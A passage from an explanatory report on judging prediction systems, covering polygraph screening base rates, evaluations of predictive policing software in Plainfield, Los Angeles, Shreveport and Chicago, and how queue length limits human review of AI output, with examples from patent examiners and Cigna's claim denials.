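| 0.70 | 0.46 | 4.1 | 45 | 458 |

Reducing the AUC from 0.90 to 0.80 roughly triples the index, and reducing the AUC from 0.90 to 0.70 multiplies the index by about six. These figures match the committee's summary in *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the report. Changing the threshold from suspicious to friendly divides the index by ten. Changing the base rate from 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies it by 999.

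The base rate matters more than the polygraph's quality here because it varies over a far wider range. This is true of polygraphs and the ways they are used, but a good enough test can overcome a low base rate, as the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition does. Under the same model, a polygraph would need an AUC of about 0.998 to catch 80% of the spies and have spies make up half of the people who fail it.

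Police detectives often have good experiences with the polygraph, but an agency can learn little about screening from them, because guilt is much more common among criminal suspects than among employees. Suppose that 10,000 suspects take the test and half of them are guilty. The suspicious threshold fails 4,000 guilty people and about 800 innocent ones, so 83% of those who fail are guilty. The friendly threshold fails 1,000 guilty people and about 20 innocent ones, so 98% of those who fail are guilty. Accuracy is higher with the suspicious threshold here, at 82% against 60%, but was higher with the friendly one among the employees, even though the test and the thresholds are the same.

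Nobody knows the true base rate of spying. The committee pointed out that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. If that were the true rate, the suspicious threshold would fail about 20,000 loyal agents for each spy. Lesser offences, such as telling a spouse something classified, are undoubtedly far more common, so failing a question about careless talk is more likely to be a correct result than failing one about espionage, even when one person answers both in the same test.

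A commission on FBI security led by former director William Webster recommended testing only the staff who could do the most harm, and claimed that this "minimizes the risk of false positives". The committee replied that this was not strictly true. Testing fewer people reduces the number of false positives and the work of investigating them, but each loyal employee who takes the test is as likely to fail as before. The share of failed tests that are false positives falls only if spies are more common in the smaller group.

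### The case for screening anyway

Supporters of the polygraph have a reasonable answer to all this arithmetic, which is that detection was never the main purpose. Fear of the test may deter people from spying or from applying for the job, and nervous employees admit things to examiners that they would not write on a form. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found in 1983 that the CIA and the National Security Agency used the polygraph largely to encourage admissions. Cumming, in a report for Congress, describes how a panel that reviewed counterintelligence at the nuclear labs accepted that the polygraph was not definitive and still considered it essential. (Cumming (2007), in *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, also notes that the CIA cited classified research in the test's favour but declined to show it to the 1983 reviewers.)

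The committee largely accepted this. It thought that screening probably had some value as a deterrent and a source of admissions, though its evidence was only anecdotal and indirect. But that value comes from people's belief in the machine. The committee found no evidence that people confess more readily to a working polygraph than to an inert box they believe is one. Defending screening on these grounds is therefore not a defence of the test's accuracy, and it may become harder as employees read the research.

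Deterrence also works with a friendly threshold, as long as employees don't know how friendly it is. Several agencies seemed to have chosen one. The Defense Department reported that 290 of 8,784 people, about 3%, had reacted significantly or volunteered information in its counterintelligence tests. In the bell-curve model, a threshold that fails 3% of loyal employees catches just under half of spies if the AUC is 0.90, and about a quarter if it is 0.80. After FBI agent Robert Hanssen was arrested for spying for Moscow, the bureau tested 700 of its staff, and its director said fewer than 1% had results that remained unresolved.

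A friendly threshold is fairly harmless if nobody relies on a pass, but after meeting officials at several agencies, including the FBI, the committee believed that many of them regarded a person who had passed as "cleared". In the table, passing at the friendly threshold lowers an employee's chance of being a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to 8 in 9,959, or about 1 in 1,245. Passing at the suspicious threshold lowers it to about 1 in 4,200. An agency that relaxes its other precautions because employees have passed could easily be less safe than one that doesn't use polygraphs. The committee judged that Hanssen could have taken three tests during his 15 years of spying, probably passed them all, and had time to do considerable damage. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, O'Neill (2026), drawing on a 27-year career with the CIA, is similarly wary of the certainty that the tests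 seem to offer.

Another defence is that a failed test only starts an investigation and never ends a career by itself. The committee agreed that agencies should use a failure only in this way, if they screened at all. Doctors likewise accept many false alarms from a cheap screening test because they can follow it with a better one, such as a biopsy. Investigators have no better test for spying. They have to look into the lives of hundreds of people, and finding nothing does not prove that someone is innocent. The Webster commission reported that the CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and that the officers concerned were in practice suspended, some for years, with a devastating effect on morale.

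How much this matters depends on the job. The committee noted that turning away a nuclear physicist harms both sides more than turning away an airport baggage screener, and that applicants, unlike employees, have not yet acquired skills and secrets that the agency would lose by rejecting them. A threshold that flags more people makes more sense when replacements are easy to find. The committee did not do a formal cost-benefit analysis, because it saw no scientific way to weigh a laboratory's morale against a slightly better chance of catching a saboteur. It still concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it at any threshold for the Energy Department's employees.

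### What the Department of Energy did with the advice

Before the committee reported, the argument in Washington was about how many more people to test. The department tested about 800 employees in its first programme in 1999 and proposed raising the number to 3,000. Congress then passed a law that covered 13,000, and widened it the following year. In 2001, with lab employees still objecting, Congress told the department to design a new programme that took the committee's findings into account.

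The department first responded in April 2003 by proposing to keep the programme. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham argued that it already complied with the advice, because it used a failed test only as a trigger for investigation. He read one recommendation fairly but did not address the committee's conclusion that the test was too inaccurate to rely on. Senators Jeff Bingaman and Pete Domenici objected, and by September the department had changed its position. Its deputy secretary told the Senate he wanted to cut the number of people subject to screening from potentially more than 20,000 to about 4,500.

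The October 2006 final rule went further and abolished general screening of applicants and employees without a specific cause. Cumming puts the expected number of tests at fewer than 2,300 a year. The rule also barred the department from denying anyone access to classified information solely because of a polygraph result, and required video and audio recording of every examination.

The reform limited polygraph testing, but less than the phrase "specific cause" suggests. The rule recognised five causes. Two of them, a foreign connection that emerges during a security review and a specific incident, give investigators a reason to suspect somebody, and so raise the base rate. But the department could also test people selected for a random security review, or people who needed access to another agency's work. An employee picked at random is no more likely to be a spy than any other employee,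 so the arithmetic of the 10,000 employees still applied to those tests.

### Later claims about accuracy, and the polygraph in 2025 and 2026

The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, has long disputed the pessimistic view. It cites 80 research projects since 1980 that found accuracy between 80% and 98%, and sees no reason why screening should be much less accurate than investigating specific incidents. The council's report also prompted the association to commission its own review, *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques*, by Gougler, Nelson and colleagues.

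Even the association's highest accuracy figure would not make the polygraph workable for screening out spies. If 1 in 1,000 employees were a spy, and the test gave the right verdict on 98% of spies and 98% of loyal employees, it would fail about 20 loyal employees for every spy it caught. At 80%, it would fail about 250. The dispute over accuracy matters a great deal to a criminal suspect, because a failed test could be strong evidence at 98% but fairly weak evidence at 80%.

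The federal government still gives tens of thousands of polygraph screening tests a year, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Under Pete Hegseth, who became defence secretary in January 2025, the Pentagon has increasingly used the polygraph to find the sources of press leaks. *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it has also asked Congress for $30.3 million over five years to develop a new version. The budget request describes contactless sensors and AI scoring of the results.

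The Pentagon has since narrowed what it means by AI. Sternstein (2026) reports in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* that the agency in charge has ruled out generative AI and the analysis of faces and voices, at least for now. The agency's statement left open whether other models would search people's language for signs of deception.

Better scoring could help. In 2003 the committee thought that computers might in theory extract more from the charts than examiners did, but that this had yet to be shown. Machine learning has improved enormously since then. The committee also objected that fear of being disbelieved produces much the same pulse and sweat as fear of being caught. That objection still applies, because no scoring method can recover a difference that the body doesn't produce. If AI nevertheless raised the AUC from 0.80 to 0.90, that would be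 a large improvement. With the threshold set to catch half of the spies, the Pentagon would then fail 70 loyal employees for each spy it caught, down from 234.

Polygraphs are better suited to the leak investigations, because these concern a known event and a small group of people. Investigators tested roughly 50 members of the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers (Loving, 2026, *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*). If one of the 50 was the leaker, the base rate was 2%, twenty times the rate in the committee's example. At an AUC of 0.90, a test using the suspicious threshold would then fail about eight innocent officers and have an 80% chance of catching the leaker. Investigators might accept a list of that length in a serious case.

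But that doesn't seem to be how the tests went. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026) describes tests on several dozen officials, and two anonymous sources said that nobody had failed the questions about leaking. If 50 innocent people were tested at the suspicious threshold, the chance that nobody would fail is less than 1 in 5,000 under the model. Unless the test was far more accurate than the committee believed possible, the examiners probably used something closer to the friendly threshold. At the friendly threshold, the chance that nobody would fail is about 82% if all 50 were innocent, and about 66% if one of them was the leaker.

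## Checking predictions against what happened: predictive policing

The Energy Department could never find out how many spies had passed its polygraph. Crime forecasts look much easier to check. Predictive policing software names places where a crime is likely during a particular shift, or people likely to be involved in violence, and a tester can compare these predictions with the incidents police later record. But the result depends heavily on what counts as a match and which baseline the forecast is measured against, and the police may change the outcome by acting on the forecast.

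### The Plainfield test

Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, bought forecasting software from PredPol (renamed Geolitica in 2021). For each police shift, the software marked boxes roughly 500 feet on each side on a map and named a type of crime likely to occur there. The Markup, a US news organisation that investigates technology, compared the forecasts for 25 February to 18 December 2018 with the city's crime reports in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023).

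Geolitica says that patrols deter crime, so a box with no reported crime might mean that the forecast was wrong or that a patrol worked. The Markup therefore removed the 129 predictions where an officer had visited the box during the shift, which left 23,631. It counted a prediction as correct if somebody reported a crime of the predicted type in the box during the shift, which lasted 11 hours and 15 minutes. Because Geolitica's boxes were often off-centre and some addresses were imprecise, it also enlarged the boxes to 600 feet, which favoured the software.

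| Type of crime | Predictions | Predictions that came true | Crimes reported | Crimes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 32 (0.6%) | 139 | 20 (14%) |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 116 | 8 (7%) |
| All predicted types | 23,631 | under 100 (under 0.5%) | 336 | 34 (10%) |

The 32 correct predictions of robbery or assault matched only 20 crimes because some predictions overlapped. The success rate depends heavily on the matching rule. When The Markup counted a reported crime of any type as a match, 18% of predictions came true.

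Police records leave out crimes that nobody reported. A national survey found that victims reported only 41% of violent crimes. If that held in Plainfield, and unreported crimes were as likely as reported ones to fall inside the boxes, the success rate for robbery and assault would rise from 0.6% to about 1.4%. The city also records only the most serious offence in each incident, so a burglary that ended in a murder would not count as a burglary.

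Plainfield's officers hardly used the software, and officials said that even the 129 visits were coincidences. Patrols therefore had little chance to change the outcomes, which made the test cleaner but left no way to tell whether patrolling the boxes would have prevented crimes. The results come from one small city in one year, and Geolitica had warned the police in Elgin, Illinois, that its software might not work well in places with little crime.

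A former Plainfield sergeant gave a more favorable account on Geolitica's website, describing a robbery that happened ten feet from a predicted location. But the software made about 80 predictions a day, so even a poor forecaster would have come that close a few times.

### Accuracy per box and day

A salesperson could still get an impressive accuracy figure from the Plainfield data. The city covers about six square miles, enough for about 670 boxes of 500 by 500 feet. Over 297 days, that makes 198,990 combinations of a box and a day, and the software can be right or wrong about each.

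For robbery and aggravated assault, the system made 5,690 predictions that did not come true and failed to predict 119 crimes. It made 5,809 errors in total and was right about the other 193,181 combinations, an accuracy of 97.1%. A forecast of no robbery or assault at any place or time would have been wrong only 139 times, an accuracy of 99.9%.

The calculation treats each shift as a whole day and assumes that no two wrong predictions or crimes fell in the same box on the same day. Some predictions must have, because the shifts overlapped. But even if half of the wrong predictions were duplicates, the accuracy would still be below 99%. The total area affects the accuracy more. Adding six square miles of empty fields to the map would raise the software's accuracy to 98.5% without improving its predictions.

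The 0.6% success rate is misleading in the other direction, because the software named so many boxes that the rate was bound to be low. It named about 19 a day for robbery and assault, while the city had about one such crime every two days. Even if all 139 crimes had fallen inside predicted boxes, with the same amount of overlap, only about 4% of the predictions would have come true.

The Markup's conclusion that the software did slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map" is too harsh for robbery and assault. If the 5,722 predictions for those crimes had been placed at random, evenly across the city and around the clock, with the same 600-foot boxes and the same shifts, about three would have matched a crime, compared with the software's 32. For burglary, about four of 10,141 random predictions would have matched, compared with roughly ten of the software's.

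But darts are easy to beat, because crime is concentrated in certain places. In Seattle, half of all reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the blocks. An officer who knows the city would beat the darts too, and Elgin's police chief wrote that many of her officers thought their own predictions were similar to the software's. A tester has to compare the software's predictions with officers' predictions to find out whether the software adds anything.

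### Forecasts by software and by crime analysts

The developers of predictive policing software argue that police have to patrol somewhere, so a forecast is useful if it beats the one they would otherwise rely on, even if no crime occurs in most of the boxes it marks. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared an algorithm with professional crime analysts in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. Two of the seven authors had founded PredPol, and five held stock in it.

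The algorithm comes from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. It divides the city into boxes 150 metres wide and estimates a crime rate for each:

Crime rate in a box = μ + the sum of θω*e*^(−ω*t*) over all past crimes in the box

Here μ is the box's long-term background rate, *t* is the number of days since each past crime, θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω determines how quickly the effect fades. If a box has a background rate of 12 crimes a year, or 0.033 a day, and θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1, a burglary yesterday adds 0.018 a day, which raises the rate by about half. After a month, that burglary adds only 0.001 a day. The software estimates μ, θ and ω from the past year's crimes, ranks the boxes and marks the top 20.

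The analysts spent between an hour and a half and four hours a day choosing the same number of boxes by whatever method they liked. To compare the forecasts fairly, Mohler and colleagues ran silent tests, scoring only forecasts that officers had not received. The table shows the share of reported crimes that fell inside the boxes. The seven-day map marks the places with the most crimes in the past week.

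| Area | Random boxes | Seven-day map | Analyst | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 0.1% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 9.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 0.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| Southwest Los Angeles | 1.0% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.7% |

The algorithm anticipated 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts did, but nearly all of the boxes it marked had no crime. In Southwest Los Angeles, it marked about 4,680 boxes over 117 days and anticipated 46 crimes, so at most about 1% of its predictions came true. That is not much better than the 0.6% in Plainfield, which shows that a success rate means little without a comparison.

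The algorithm's lead also depends on what it is compared with. In Los Angeles, the seven-day map did at least as well as the analyst, and the algorithm's advantage was a factor of 1.6 over the map, compared with 2.2 over the analyst. In Southwest Los Angeles, 97% of the algorithm's boxes were the same the next day and 62% were the same a month later. A plain map of the past year's crimes might therefore have done nearly as well, but the trial reported accuracy only for maps of the past three and seven days. However, Mohler and colleagues cite earlier studies in which statistical models beat standard hot-spot maps.

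### Whether better forecasts reduce crime

Mohler and colleagues also sent officers to the boxes. On each of 510 days in three Los Angeles police divisions, officers received either the algorithm's map or the analyst's, chosen at random. The maps looked identical, and the officers didn't know there were two kinds. The researchers reported that patrols using the algorithm's map reduced crime by 7.4%.

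That figure compares an average amount of patrolling in the algorithm's boxes with no patrolling there. On days with the algorithm's map, each extra 1,000 minutes of patrol in the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime. On days with the analyst's map, the effect was about half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the two effects could also easily be due to chance, so the trial did not show that the algorithm's map reduced crime more than the analyst's.

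CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, calls this one "Promising" but mistakenly describes the 7.4% as a comparison with the analysts' patrols.

The 7.4% figure has another problem. The random draw determined which map officers carried, but not how long they spent in the boxes. They went there when they had time to spare, and they probably had less on days with a lot of crime. This alone could make crime look lower on days with more patrolling.

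An experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested more directly whether predictions help. In 2012, three police districts received maps of blocks where a statistical model predicted property crime in the coming month, while three similar districts used ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups had overtime money for extra operations. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), by the research organisation RAND, found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with predictions.

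The experiment covered only six districts, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The districts also used the maps differently. In two of them, officers worked closely with detectives and stopped people for minor violations, and property crime fell by 35% relative to the comparison districts in the first four months. The improvement did not last, and the hours officers put in also fell sharply. RAND could not tell whether the extra work had caused the early drop, let alone whether the predictions had.

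### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago's police made predictions about people instead of places. In March 2013 the department gave its district commanders a list of 426 people at high risk of being killed. The model counted how often police had arrested each person with someone who later became a homicide victim, and how often with an associate of such a victim. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, followed the people on the list for a year.

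The people on the list were in unusual danger. About 0.7% of them were victims of homicide within the year, more than 200 times the rate among residents without a criminal record. But only three of the city's 405 homicide victims were on the list, so even if everyone listed had been fully protected, 402 people would still have been killed. The other 423 of the 426 people listed survived the year, which gives a false positive index of 141, or 141 false positives for each correct prediction.

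Saunders and colleagues mainly tested whether being on the list made a difference. They compared the people on it with others who had similar risk scores, ages and arrest records but were not listed. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although this estimate rests on only nine arrests. Commanders had received little guidance, and most simply told their officers to contact the people listed. The police department explained the arrests by saying that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting, although the list was meant to identify possible victims.

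The model's developers later reported that 29% of the top 400 people in a newer version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is far higher than 0.7%, but it covers a longer period and many more outcomes than being killed. If "involved" includes arrests for shootings, officers' use of the list may also have raised the figure.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) examined how the department ran the later versions but did not measure how well the scores predicted shootings. By July 2018 almost 400,000 people had a score, because the model covered everyone police had arrested in the previous four years. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. One commander estimated that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but 16% were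 confirmed members in the department's data.

Nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5 of the model. When RAND published its study of version 1, the Chicago police said they were already using version 5. The city ended the programme in November 2019. Anyone who buys an AI system that the supplier updates every few months will have the same problem, because a careful field test can take longer than each version stays in use.

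### The Chicago model reported as 90% accurate

A new model for predicting crime in Chicago had an average AUC of about 0.90, according to the 2021 preprint *Precise Event-level Prediction of Urban Crime Reveals Signature of Enforcement Bias* (Rotaru, Huang and colleagues). The University of Chicago's *Algorithm predicts crime a week in advance* reported this AUC as "about 90% accuracy", and the model made headlines in 2022 for predicting crime with 90% accuracy.

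The researchers divided the city into tiles about 1,000 feet across. They trained the model on three years of crime records and tested it on the following year. The model predicted, about a week ahead, whether a tile would have at least one violent crime, or at least one property crime, on a given day. The researchers counted a prediction as correct even if the crime came a day early or late, and they left out tiles with crimes on fewer than 5% of days. They compared the results with simple statistical models, which did poorly, and with an earlier neural network, which had an AUC of 0.83. They did not compare the model with a crime analyst, and no officer patrolled in response to its predictions.

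At one threshold, Rotaru and colleagues report a typical sensitivity of 78% and a false positive rate just under 20%. In the lowest-crime tiles they kept, a crime occurs on about one day in 20, so about 14% of three-day periods contain one if crimes occur independently. At those rates, roughly 40% of the model's alarms in such a tile would be right, even counting a crime one day before or after the predicted day. That may be a good forecast, but a police commander who had read "90% accuracy" would probably expect more of the alarms to be right.

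Ishanu Chattopadhyay, the senior author, said that police should not use the model to swarm neighbourhoods. The team used the model partly to study the police. When they simulated a rise in crime, predicted arrests went up in wealthy areas and down in poor ones. They interpreted this as a sign that police move resources towards the wealthy.

### When police act on a prediction

If a patrol prevents the crime that the software predicted, the prediction counts as a false alarm. In Southwest Los Angeles, the share of crimes inside the algorithm's boxes was 4.7% when officers didn't have its map and 3.9% when they did. The drop is small enough to be chance, but Mohler and colleagues expected one because effective patrols would prevent some of the predicted crimes.

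Patrols can also make a forecast look better, because officers in a box may discover an offence, such as drug possession, that nobody would otherwise have recorded. A tester who knows only how many predictions came true can't tell how far these two effects cancel out. Silent tests avoid both effects, and Plainfield's police ran something close to one by accident.

The second effect does more lasting damage if the software learns from the new records. Suppose two districts each have 100 crimes a month, of which residents report about 40. A patrol discovers another 10 wherever it goes. One month, the first district happens to have one more report than the second, so the software sends the patrol there. The first district now records about 50 crimes and the second about 40, so the software keeps sending the patrol back to the first. After a year, the first district has about 120 more crimes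 on record, although the two are equally dangerous. The software's forecast that the first district would record more crime has come true every month.

Such a loop was possible in real systems. According to CrimeSolutions, the Los Angeles programme fed back into the model the crimes that officers discovered in the predicted places. In Chicago, later versions of the list used arrests to calculate scores, including arrests that ended in acquittal or without charges. If a high score brought police attention that led to an arrest, the arrest could then raise the score. The Chicago Office of Inspector General recommended that future models treat arrests with and without convictions differently.

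Such errors harm the people who live in the predicted places. In an earlier investigation of 38 places that used Geolitica's software, The Markup found that the software disproportionately sent officers to neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents. That alone does not prove a feedback loop, because reported crime may really be higher there, but a model trained only on police records can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

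Developers can weaken the feedback loop by leaving out offences that police mostly discover themselves. Rotaru and colleagues excluded drug crimes and used offences such as burglary and assault, which victims are more likely to report, but they acknowledge that some bias could remain.

The insurer from the first example has a similar problem if it investigates only the claims its AI system flags. Any fraud the system misses goes into the records as an honest claim, and the next version learns to let the same kind of fraud through. The insurer can prevent this by sending a random sample of unflagged claims to its investigators, who should not know which claims the system flagged.

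### Law and use in 2026

Most of the programmes described here have ended. The Los Angeles police no longer have a contract with PredPol, and Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but told The Markup that it had not bought the code that made the predictions. SoundThinking already sold its own patrol-management software.

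Interest in predictive policing continues. In August 2025 the British government announced plans for an AI-assisted map of England and Wales, due by 2030, that would show where crime is likely to happen. American restrictions are mostly local. Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol began, banned predictive policing in 2020.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It allows systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime, and the ban does not generally cover forecasts about places, such as Geolitica's boxes.

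The word "solely" could matter a great deal for a system like Chicago's, where police staff reviewed the model's scores and changed some of the names before commanders received the first list. Whether such a review takes a system outside the ban may depend on how much the reviewers contribute.

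## Working out the queue and the minutes per item

Reviewers can't contribute much to a decision if they have no time to examine it. Anyone who knows the length of the queue and the size of the team can work out how much time there is. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the condition for real review as an inequality:

Volume × time per item ≤ review capacity

Volume is the number of items that need review in a period, time per item is how long a reviewer needs to check one properly, and review capacity is the reviewer time available in that period. If volume multiplied by time per item exceeds review capacity, either some items go unreviewed or reviewers give each one less time than it needs.

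The insurer's system flags 10,890 claims a month. If a proper check takes 10 minutes, checking them all takes 1,815 hours. If the insurer has three reviewers who each work 150 hours a month, they have 450 hours in total, or about 2.5 minutes per flag.

The reviewers could instead spend the full 10 minutes on each flag and stop when the month ends. They would get through 2,700 flags, a quarter of the queue. In random order, those flags would include about 220 of the 900 frauds. If the reviewers started with the highest scores, they would reach about 760, assuming that scores follow the same kind of bell curves as in the polygraph calculation. The insurer could get the same result by raising the threshold until the queue fits the team. It would miss about 140 frauds, which may be much better than giving all 10,890 flags a quarter of the time they need. The exact number missed depends on how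 many honest claims have very high scores, so the insurer should measure it on its own data.

An approval queue has no such threshold. The company whose AI drafts 10,000 customer replies a week needs 333 hours a week to spend two minutes on each draft, or nearly ten people reviewing for 35 hours each. A buyer who is told that "a person checks every output" can ask how many outputs and reviewers there are. Dividing the reviewers' total hours by the number of outputs gives the maximum average time per item.

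### Why waits grow before the team is full

Meeting the capacity condition exactly is not enough, because items arrive unevenly and vary in difficulty. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result of queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, to people who review AI output:

Average wait = *u* ÷ (1 − *u*) × (1 + *v*) ÷ 2 × average time per item

*u* is utilisation, the share of the time that the reviewers are busy. *v* measures how much the time per item varies. It is the variance of that time divided by the square of its average, so it is 0 if every item takes equally long. The first factor causes the problem, because 1 − *u* shrinks towards zero as the reviewers get busier.

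The table shows one reviewer who takes 10 minutes per item on average, with *v* equal to 1. The last column shows how long the reviewer needs to clear 30 extra items while new ones keep arriving at the usual rate.

| Utilisation | Average wait | Working time to clear 30 extra items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes | 10 hours |
| 80% | 40 minutes | 25 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 50 hours |
| 95% | 3.2 hours | 100 hours |
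| 99% | 16.5 hours | 500 hours |

A reviewer can't save idle minutes from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon. They can work off a backlog only when they have spare time, and at 99% utilisation they have almost none.

Large teams that share a queue suffer less from this. Twelve reviewers would give the insurer 1,800 hours, which is slightly too few, so its backlog would keep growing. Thirteen would be busy 93% of the time, but the average wait would be only about ten minutes if we count them in the formula as one reviewer who works 13 times as fast.

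The bigger danger for such a team is a surge in flags. Suppose storms raise the number of flags by half for one month. The 13 reviewers would end that month with 773 hours of unfinished work, and with only 135 spare hours in a normal month, they would need nearly six months to catch up. Fifteen reviewers would be busy 81% of the time in a normal month and would catch up after the same surge in just over a month.

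The time per item should also include any later work it causes. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, a person spends 30 minutes checking a draft, but 15% of drafts come back later with an error the check missed, and each of these takes another 2 hours 20 minutes on average. The average time per task with AI is therefore 51 minutes, a saving of nine. But if a task arrives every two hours, the occasional long repair delays the tasks behind it and raises the average wait from 33 minutes to 42, which cancels the saving. A busier team gains more from AI. If working by hand would keep the team busy 90% of the time, using AI cuts the average wait from about five hours to three.

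A company that measured only the 30 minutes of checking would think it had halved the work. This mistake is easy to make when a different department or the customers have to deal with the errors.

### How a long queue changes the checking

So far the time per item has been fixed, but reviewers can shorten it. Bartolucci and Vivo work out that a sensible reviewer would check less when the queue is long.

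Suppose that a draft contains an error with probability π and that an error that escapes costs *K*. Each minute of reviewer time costs θ, which includes the delay to everything else in the queue. Checking for *r* minutes reduces the risk to π*e*^(−κ*r*), where κ measures how effective the checking is. The total expected cost is then θ*r* + *K*π*e*^(−κ*r*). The first moment of checking pays for itself only if κ*K*π is greater than θ, so the reviewer should pass a draft unread if its risk is below

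π* = θ ÷ (κ*K*)

If the risk is higher, the reviewer should check until it has fallen to π* and then stop.

For example, suppose an escaped error costs $60 and each minute of checking removes about 39% of the remaining risk (κ = 0.5). On a quiet day, a minute costs $0.60, so the threshold is 2%. A draft with a 5% risk gets nearly two minutes, and one with a 20% risk gets nearly five. On a busy day, delays raise the cost of a minute to $3 and the threshold to 10%. The 5% draft then goes out unread, while the 20% draft gets less than a minute and a half and goes out with a 10% risk.

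The effect can reinforce itself, because risky drafts take longer to check and so lengthen the queue. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's simulations, a shift towards riskier drafts raised the threshold from 11% to 33%. The simulation's parameters are invented, and the model has not been fitted to any real team. But it explains how reviewers could end up approving doubtful work while remaining as conscientious as before.

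Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013) reached a similar conclusion about diagnosis with an earlier model, in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*. In their model, a tester runs imperfect tests one after another on each customer while others wait. The best policy is to keep testing until the probability of a given diagnosis leaves a middle range, then decide. The range narrows as the queue grows, so the tester should settle for less certainty. Sometimes the tester should even choose a diagnosis that the test results point against, which would never make sense without a queue.

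*Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Kremer and de Véricourt, 2023) tested this policy in a laboratory and found that people reacted too little to the queue. They stopped testing too soon when it was short and too late when it was long, so they were less accurate than they could have been and kept others waiting longer. So a manager who adds reviewers can't assume that they will use all the extra time for checking.

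Pressure does not always push reviewers towards approval. Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes (2017), in *Gatekeeping under Congestion*, studied more than 350,000 visits to the emergency department of a British hospital, where doctors decide whether to admit patients or send them home. When crowding rose by one standard deviation, avoidable admissions rose by 7.7%. Wrongful discharges fell by 3.3%, although that result is only weakly significant. Busy doctors seem to have leaned towards the mistake they feared less. The hospital had a unit where doctors could send patients they were unsure about for up to 24 hours. The unit prevented an estimated 93 avoidable admissions and 12 wrongful discharges for every 1,000 patients sent there.

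### Patent examiners with less time

The best evidence on what reviewers do with less time comes from the US Patent Office. Its examiners search earlier patents and publications for anything that would make an invention old or obvious. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who can't give a reason to reject it has to grant the patent. Approval is therefore the easy default, as it is for a reviewer in an approval queue.

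Each promotion cuts a patent examiner's time allowance per application by 10% to 15%. For applications about artificial intelligence, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at pay grade 7 to 23.4 hours at grade 14. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used these cuts as a natural experiment. They followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications and compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. Supervisors assign applications roughly at random within a field, so promotion should not change the kind of application an examiner receives.

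The share of applications that examiners granted rose by 19 percentage points between grades 7 and 14, or by 10 after allowing for years of experience. The average grant rate was 68%. Examiners also searched less. The share of cited earlier work that they found themselves rather than received from the applicant fell by five points, or two after allowing for experience. Rejections for obviousness, which take the most time to argue, made up a smaller share of all rejections.

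The extra patents were probably worse. Among inventions whose owners also applied in Europe and Japan, those approved by grade-14 examiners were seven percentage points less likely to succeed in both places than those approved by grade-7 examiners.

Senior examiners also work with less supervision after promotion. But grants rose even after the early promotions, which don't formally reduce supervision, though Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors may have relaxed informally. The grant rate typically jumped after a promotion and later drifted down, which fits examiners learning to cope with less time better than it fits examiners who have stopped trying.

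A 2010 reform provides a separate check, because the office gave every examiner two more hours per application, whatever their grade. In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, Frakes and Wasserman (2020) found that patents on secondary features of drugs, such as the dosage, looked more valid after the change, judging by European decisions and by how often the patents ended up in court. Promotions made patents on these features look less valid but had no such effect on patents on active ingredients, which are easier to assess. Reviewers may therefore be able to work faster on simple items without much harm.

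Halving their time made the patent examiners more lenient, but they still rejected many applications. The insurer's three reviewers would lose three quarters of their time per item. No one can infer the effect of this from the patent data, because cutting 45 hours to 23 may be very different from cutting 10 minutes to 2.5.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

At some point the time per item is too short for any review. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the US health insurer Cigna. Software compares the treatment on each claim with a list of diagnoses that justify it. If they don't match, a company doctor signs the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials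 took about 10 seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At 10 minutes each, they would take 50,000.

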